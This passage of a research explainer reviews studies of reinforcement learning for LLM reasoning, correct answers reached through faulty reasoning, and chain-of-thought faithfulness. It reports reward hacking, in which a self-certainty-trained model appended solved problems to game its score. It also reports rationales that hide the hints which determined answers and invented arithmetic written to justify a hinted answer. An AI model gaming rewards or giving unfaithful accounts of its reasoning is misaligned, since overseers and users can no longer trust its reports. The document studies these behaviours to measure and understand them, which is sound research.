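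The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than the trained one with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

A small invented case with two questions shows how both scores can move in opposite directions:

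| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving question 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving question 2 | 2% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of shift in the 7-billion-parameter model's results on Minerva. After training, there were more problems that the model solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it never solved.

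A high pass@k could come from lucky guesses, so researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5 percent, and 24 of these had at least one valid path. For the trained model, 23 of 25 such problems did. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's score on GSM8K, although the check covered few problems.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They used perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised likelihood. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more probable solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that these reasoning paths already existed in the base model. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it comes from only two competition problems, with 16 solutions each.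 An average over tokens can also hide one rare, decisive token among hundreds of predictable ones.

The formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, so pass@k should rise for every k. The loss at high k must therefore come from the ways real training departs from this ideal. Real training uses a few samples per question, and every update for one question also changes the model's behaviour on others. Many researchers also leave out the penalty, but when Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@128 fell further.

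He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found one cause in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, so a proof with a faulty step could never earn a reward. The trained model again did better than the original with few attempts and worse with many, up to 512.

They then ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability before training, and checked which ones had become more probable. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely and almost never raised that of the least likely ones, a pattern that He and colleagues call rank bias. It matters for pass@k because a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts depends on those rare proofs. GRPO's formula doesn't favour likely proofs, so they suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser, which turns scores into parameter changes.

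Their remedy reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter if it is one of the more probable proofs in its group. In one pass through 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model proved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860, and the best version with the new reward 8,065. Pass@k also rose substantially at large k, but fell slightly with one or two attempts. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from a flaw in the training method that researchers can correct.

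### Replies in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide newly learned abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of success with 256 attempts is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. Most updates in ordinary training go to problems like this. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

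Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable. Part of this could be chance, since a model with a 0.2 percent success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time.

A second experiment is more convincing. It updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. These updates use a fixed reward of −1 for a wrong answer, without subtracting the group average, so they can still lower the probability of the failed solutions. This leaves more probability for other outputs, including rare correct solutions.

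Their full method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the base model's. The method clearly prevents most of the loss, but there is little evidence that it adds ability.

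The result may also depend on which model the training starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a model from the pretraining stage raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly improved pass@1. However, 32 attempts is a low limit, because some of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested overtook the trained ones only after hundreds of attempts.

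Two other papers support the narrower view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training does the most harm on problems that the base model solves only with repeated sampling, and recommends keeping the base model's distribution on those problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training changes a model's output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

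Pass@k alone can't settle the dispute. The model that Talwar and colleagues trained towards an exponent of 1.5 also did better with many attempts, although its training used no information about correctness. A higher pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned something new from its rewards, and Chen and colleagues show why a lower one doesn't rule this out.

Yue and colleagues did find that distillation, where a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, clearly expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Their distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they plotted. Unlike a reward of 1 or 0, the stronger model's solutions contain steps that the smaller model might never have sampled.

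### Rewarding confidence

A reward can also be computed from the model's next-token distributions, without an answer key. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty is the average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p), where p is the model's next-token distribution and U is uniform over the vocabulary. It is high when the model concentrates probability on a few tokens.

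The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared this reward with two others. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and in CRUXEval-O the model predicts the output of short programs.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Right answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
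| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models trained on self-certainty scored within a few points of those trained on the answer key in mathematics and scored higher in programming, which wasn't part of the training. Some of these gains come from learning to respond properly. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2 percent on GSM8K before training because it mostly wrote repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt. It scored 71.1 percent after training on self-certainty, and it can't have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence.

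The reward is also easy to exploit. When Zhao and colleagues computed the reward with a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The familiar text raised its score, and accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. This didn't happen when the scoring model changed along with the trained model.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy instead. Their reward is the average over tokens of

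Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is the expected log-probability of the next token, so the reward is close to a length-normalised log-likelihood. Its highest possible value is zero, and a model can reach it by writing the same text every time, whether or not the answer is right. The reward can help only if accuracy improves before the model gets that far.

In their experiments, reinforcement learning on correct answers closed the gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards, including a format reward that only checks whether the model presents its answer in the expected form.

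| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% |
| Self-certainty | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% |
| Low entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

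On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers. The gains on those benchmarks show that a model can adapt to a set of questions, but they don't establish a general improvement in reasoning. On GSM8K, which had separate test questions, the entropy reward beat the format reward by more than one point for only one of six models, Mistral-7B.

Zhao and colleagues report that rewarding low entropy made training collapse, but Prabhudesai and colleagues found it was the best reward on average. The effect evidently depends on the model and the training settings. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding average self-certainty gives lasting gains, and proposes using the signal more selectively.

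### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that the reward need not contain any useful information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured the gain on MATH500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format | 13.8 |

The effect appears mostly in certain models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards helped Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle.

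Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose an update can raise a probability by at most 20 percent. A token at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.90 can't reach its limit of 1.08 because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases for rare tokens but never for very common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing code, which works well for this model. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of solutions using code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent.

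A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that accuracy after reinforcement learning is close to what the model gets before it with greedy decoding and no chat template. Much of the apparent gain would then come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a well-prompted version of the original model.

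In experiments by Prabhudesai and colleagues, random rewards and format rewards gave scores within half a point of each other on all five benchmarks, so random rewards may have done little more than improve the format of their model's answers.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that leaked test problems can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Using newly generated arithmetic problems, they trained two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same solutions with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had seen another 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused text. When the later version had written the solutions, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

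In another test, the questions were replaced with random tokens, but the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was kept. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. Most of the large gains reported are from the best of many runs, and average gains were much smaller. Still, a model can't learn arithmetic from random questions with random rewards, so these runs must have brought out something it could already nearly do.

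Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random rewards. An accuracy gain for this model is therefore weak evidence that a new reward measures correctness.

### Small models and frontier systems

Nearly all these measurements come from open models with about 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues mostly used smaller ones, and Yue and colleagues went up to 32 billion. Many of the studies also rely on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improves with random rewards. The training runs were short compared with those of leading AI companies. For a frontier system, the number of attempts a base model needs to overtake its trained version could therefore be very different, or too large to be practical.

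The AI system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture can't have been repeating a proof from its training text, because none existed. But we can't tell from this result how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the system also had days of computation and a way to check its work. To find out, someone would have to run the base model in the same system with the same number of attempts.

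On very hard problems, it may not matter much in practice whether training adds ability or concentrates what the base model already has. If a base model would find a proof of an open problem once in a billion attempts, the proof is within its distribution, but sampling it would take an impractical amount of compute. Training that raised the chance to one in a hundred would allow the problem to be solved.

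## How often does a correct answer rest on faulty reasoning?

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026) examined 154 correct answers that three leading models gave to very hard physics questions. They found an error in the reasoning behind 24 of these answers, but only two of the errors undermined the argument for the answer. In other studies, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning ranges from a few percent to more than half. Much of the difference comes from how hard the questions are and what each study counts as faulty.

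### Right answers from faulty paths

A path can reach the right answer because two mistakes cancel. Here is one for Henry's bike ride, where the stops are 25 miles apart:

- The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 55.
- The first stop is at mile 20, so the stops are 55 − 20 = 25 miles apart.

Both subtractions are wrong. The first result is 10 too high and the second is 10 too low.

A guess can also look like a derivation. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers:

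- 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3².
- The sum of the first n odd numbers is therefore n², so the answer is 50² = 2,500.

Every equation here is true, but three cases don't prove a rule for all n. The same method fails if we put points on a circle, join every pair with a line and count the regions. One to five points give at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not the 32 we'd expect from doubling.

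Someone looking for false statements would reject the bike solution and accept the one about odd numbers. So studies that look for false steps measure something different from studies that look for guesses.

Whatever the definition, faulty paths should make up more of the right answers on harder questions. Let v be the probability that a model writes a valid path, and g the probability that a faulty path ends in the right answer anyway. If valid paths always end in the right answer, the share of right answers with a faulty path is

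(1 − v)g / (v + (1 − v)g)

| Valid paths (v) | Faulty share if g = 10% | Faulty share if g = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 9% | 20% |
| 20% | 29% | 50% |

The last column corresponds to random guessing among four options, as on GPQA.

### Early measurements on school arithmetic

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In each of several rounds of answer-based training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer. In step-based training, it trained on solutions written by people.

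Annotators then checked 200 right answers from each system for major mistakes. A major mistake was a false step, or one that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. Each system chose its answer from 96 samples, either by majority vote or with a verifier's scores:

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a major mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
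| Step-based | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer-based | Verifier trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Step-based | Verifier trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step-based | Verifier trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training led to nearly the same number of wrong answers, but answer-based training more often produced correct answers with mistakes in the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 percent rate would be 7.9 percent if a mistake counted only when both annotators reported it, and 31.7 percent if one report was enough.

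Some of the mistakes were also minor. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three outings a day, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but between these steps it wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

Surprisingly, the scores of the verifier trained on final-answer labels agreed more often with human labels of the steps (85 percent of the time) than with the labels it was trained on (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the verifier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics, because faulty steps may lead to the right answer more often in other fields.

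Khalifa and colleagues used the same definition of a major mistake to test GRACE, their method of choosing each step with a trained discriminator. On 200 GSM8K questions that both GRACE and greedy decoding answered correctly, people found mistakes in 5.0 percent of GRACE's solutions and 9.0 percent of the greedy ones. These are only 10 and 18 solutions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate check using GPT-3.5, 9.8 percent of the solutions behind a majority answer contained mistakes, compared with 7.0 percent of greedy ones, even though voting had improved the answers.

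*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a much higher rate, with flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of right answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study counts a solution as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on the study's own measure of reasoning. By this standard, 55 percent of the right answers on GSM8K had flawed reasoning behind them, far more than people found there in 2022 and 2023. The threshold probably excludes many solutions that a human checker would accept.

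### Strong models on hard questions

The physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues selected 79 that require several steps of reasoning and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a numbered solution. Physicists checked about three quarters of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models debated all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

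The 24 errors behind right answers were of four kinds:

| Kind of error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory attempt, or repaired later | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a calculation, without affecting the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 |

About 16 percent of right answers therefore came with some error, but only about 1 percent (two answers) depended on a faulty argument. One of the two was about a mute on a violin bridge. The model argued that a value goes down because an amplitude decreases, but the question was about a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass.

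These figures depend on difficult judgements. The physicists and the language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79 percent of the time. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51 percent of the time. The definition of an error also excludes plausible but unsupported claims, so the solution about odd numbers would probably pass.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, count such guesses. They look for solutions that replace the derivation a question is meant to test with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying out numbers. Eleven models solved competition and HLE problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of language models judged the solutions. These are six of the results:

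| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions, with right or wrong answers, to easy problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to HLE problems.

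Experts labelled 300 solutions to test the panel. The panel missed 39 percent of the shortcuts they identified and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel made more misses than false alarms on this set. But with these error rates, it would overcount shortcuts wherever they made up less than about 30 percent of solutions. The low measured rate of shortcuts on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, so it is unclear whether the rates for the stronger models are too high or too low.

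A shortcut can still be valid reasoning. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But checking the product proves the answer, since a number has only one prime factorisation. Another model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed," which was plainly a guess.

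In a further test, three of the models received a strict instruction to derive the answer or abstain. Accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, while the share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers that the panel attributed to shortcuts.

### Full proofs

Proof grading tests whether a model can write a valid reasoning path when asked for one, because only a valid proof gets full marks. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) graded models' full solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, at a time when models still struggled with proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), which contains human judgements of more than 5,000 proofs, found that accuracy fell by 8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30 percent for OpenAI's o3 when a correct proof was required as well as a correct final answer.

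Those results no longer describe the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers several proof contests, including the 2026 USA olympiad, on which GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The best AI score a year earlier was 35 out of 42. RedNote said it had submitted the solutions to the organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

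Research problems were still harder in mid-2026. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that in a June test of ten such problems, expert graders accepted six or seven of the best model's proofs. They allowed minor flaws that would be easy to fix.

A model that scores well on proofs may still reason less carefully when a user wants only an answer. GPT-5.5 earned a nearly perfect score on the USA olympiad, but on other problems that didn't ask for a proof, the panel of judges attributed a fifth of its correct answers to shortcuts.

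### Training on reasoning from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need valid reasoning to reach right answers. They trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct route. The trace listed the cells that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined and the estimated length of a route through each one. A program can check every entry in such a trace, which isn't possible for reasoning in ordinary language.

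For some models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with the log of an unrelated one. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind as in training:

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct routes | Correct routes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Own | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
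| Random walls | Own | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Models trained on swapped traces found at least as many correct routes, although their traces were never valid. In a smaller experiment, mixing in a few swapped traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them raised it again. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent traces matter more for accuracy than correct ones.

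They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. For the model trained on random walls with its own traces, correct routes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of these with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. Multiplying the two figures shows where the gain came from:

| Share of all test mazes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct route, valid trace | 46% | 39% |
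| Correct route, invalid trace | 11% | 50% |

The whole gain came from routes with invalid traces. On mazes without loops, trace validity stayed at about 98 percent, so rewarding answers doesn't always make reasoning worse. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that discusses these experiments, argues that we have little reason to expect rewarding answers to make reasoning more valid.

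It is less clear how far this applies to reasoning in ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from training Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, in the same ways, and they cite a companion study on question answering. They acknowledge that these results are harder to interpret because the earlier training of such models is unknown. They claim only that written steps need not be meaningful to a reader.

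The maze test is also very strict, since one illegal entry invalidates a trace that can run to thousands of tokens. Many of the errors in the physics solutions were harmless by comparison. A maze model can also evidently find a route without a relevant trace, whereas a language model often needs its written intermediate results to finish a long calculation. The experiments show that accurate answers don't require valid reasoning in every task, but we can't use them to estimate how often a correct physics answer rests on faulty reasoning.

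### What checking the steps changes

Selecting solutions by their final answer removes paths with wrong answers but doesn't change the proportion of valid to faulty paths among the rest. Training on correct answers has a similar weakness, because it rewards the valid and faulty paths to them equally. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question that asks at which temperature water molecules form a rigid lattice: 0, 32, 100 or 212 °C. One path reaches the correct answer, 0 °C, by claiming that the other three are boiling points. Rewarding that answer would reinforce the false claim that water boils at 32 °C.

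In tests on GPQA, reasoning paths were often wrong even when most samples agreed on the right answer. This finding motivated training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer paths whose reasoning the model itself rated as correct. With greedy decoding, the model then scored 35.5 percent, compared with 33.7 percent after training on majority answers.

A step-level judge can reduce the share of correct answers that have faulty paths, but its accuracy limits the reduction. If 29 percent of correct answers have faulty paths, a judge that misses 39 percent of the faulty paths and rejects 17 percent of the valid ones would lower the share to 16 percent among the correct answers it accepts.

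Seeing the correct answer doesn't necessarily help a judge find errors in solutions that reach it. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the physics solutions. Without a reference answer, the models named the exact first false step in 26 percent of faulty solutions on average. When they also saw the correct answer, their error detection rate rose by 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers. For the 24 solutions that contained an error but had the right answer, the rate fell by 8 points, which could be chance.

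The researchers then gave seven of the judges a false reference answer that matched the solution's wrong answer. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 55 percent of the 177 cases where a judge had found the exact first error without a reference, it accepted the solution when given the false one.

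Reference answers can be wrong outside an experiment too. Of the 99 HLE physics questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. A test of how well a judge checks reasoning should therefore include solutions that the judge sees without a reference answer.

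## Does a generated rationale explain why the model gave its answer?

Checking every step of a rationale shows whether the reasoning is sound, but the model may still have reached its answer in some other way. Experiments that alter the question or the rationale show that the written text often affects the answer, mostly on problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. They also show that a rationale can leave out what determined the answer.

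### Plausible, valid and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Neither is the same as validity, which depends only on the steps themselves. Even two of these properties together don't guarantee the third:

| Rationale | Plausible | Valid | Faithful |
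|---|---|---|---|
| A model recalls that Henry's stops are 25 miles apart, then writes 60 − 15 = 45 and 45 − 20 = 25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model works out 60 − 20 = 40 and answers 40 for that reason | Yes, to a hasty reader | No | Yes |
| A model works out that you should switch doors in the Monty Hall problem | No, to many readers | Yes | Yes |

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one from the other two. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, because your first choice is wrong that often. Many people refuse to believe this argument, although it is short and correct.

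Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. Human ratings therefore measure only plausibility. Testing whether explanations are useful doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that explains an answer by highlighting words in the input, choosing random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

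They also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the computation leaves something out. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

### What likelihood and voting contribute

A rationale with a high likelihood resembles the text that usually follows such a question. Readers are used to the same kind of text, so likelihood is close to plausibility. It has no direct connection with faithfulness, because the explanations in the training text are mostly people's accounts of how people solve problems, and a model can imitate them without solving problems the same way.

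*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it generated a description of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This description is probable text because people usually explain addition that way, but it leaves out the lookup table.

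An explanation that the model writes after its answer can't have produced that answer, but a reasoning path written before the answer could have. If the final answer was chosen by vote, though, showing a single path is misleading even if that path did produce its own answer. Suppose 18 wins the vote on the duck problem with 24 of 40 solutions. Showing the user one of those 24 paths suggests that its calculation determined the final answer, but 18 would still have won with 23 votes without it. A faithful account would have to include the vote count.

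### Testing whether the answer depends on the text

The probability of the answer, p(a | x, r), is conditioned on both the question x and the rationale r. But the model may be able to answer from the question alone, in which case the rationale makes no difference. We can test this by cutting, altering or replacing the rationale and seeing whether the probability changes.

*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the version that cuts step i and everything after it:

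sᵢ = ln p(a | x, r) − ln p(a | x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here is how it would work for the answer 18 in the duck problem, with invented probabilities for two models that write the same rationale:

| Text before the answer | Model that needs the working: p(18) | Drop | Model that recalls the answer: p(18) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| … and "3 + 4 = 7" | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
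| … and "16 − 7 = 9" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Complete rationale | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

A reader who saw only the two rationales couldn't tell the models apart.

A large drop shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text may still leave out other things the answer depends on. A small drop is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may have several ways to compute √144 = 12, so deleting the step "12 × 12 = 144" might not change the answer even if the model would normally have used it. The answer may also change only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

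*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. In one, the researchers cut off the rationale after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there. For example, in one question, 30 percent of a population owned a television, and 24 percent of those owned at least four. The model correctly answered that 7.2 percent of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the rationale, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

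The columns on changed answers give an average over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the text:

| Task | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

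The model's answers depended on its rationale for algebra and hardly at all for school science. The science result was almost inevitable, because a model that gets 96 percent of questions right both with and without a rationale must give the same answer to at least 92 percent of them.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole rationale with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy over having no rationale, so the benefit of a rationale came from its content and not just from the extra computation. Paraphrasing the rationale hardly changed accuracy, so the exact wording didn't matter much.

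On seven of the eight tasks, a rationale changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models give less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* disputes this measure because it may largely track accuracy. The ARC result supports this objection. A more accurate model relies less on its rationale, but that rationale isn't necessarily a worse account of how the model reached its answer.

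A step's influence on the answer also depends on its position in the path. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps in bracket-matching, logic and arithmetic problems that the model had answered correctly. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the effect on the answer vanishes 70 to 85 percent of the way through the path. Someone who reads only the end of a rationale may therefore be reading the part that influenced the answer least.

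### Hints that the rationale doesn't mention

Researchers can also change the prompt and check whether the rationale mentions the effect. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this method. Barez and colleagues describe a version in which the correct option in the prompt's examples always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. The rationales never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for whichever option the model had picked.

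The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the question affected the answer only through what the rationale says, a feature that no rationale mentions shouldn't be able to change the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They added hints to MMLU and GPQA questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues retell one example in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model invented arithmetic that led to 4.

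Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint, then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. This happened in 69.7 percent of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint made a big difference:

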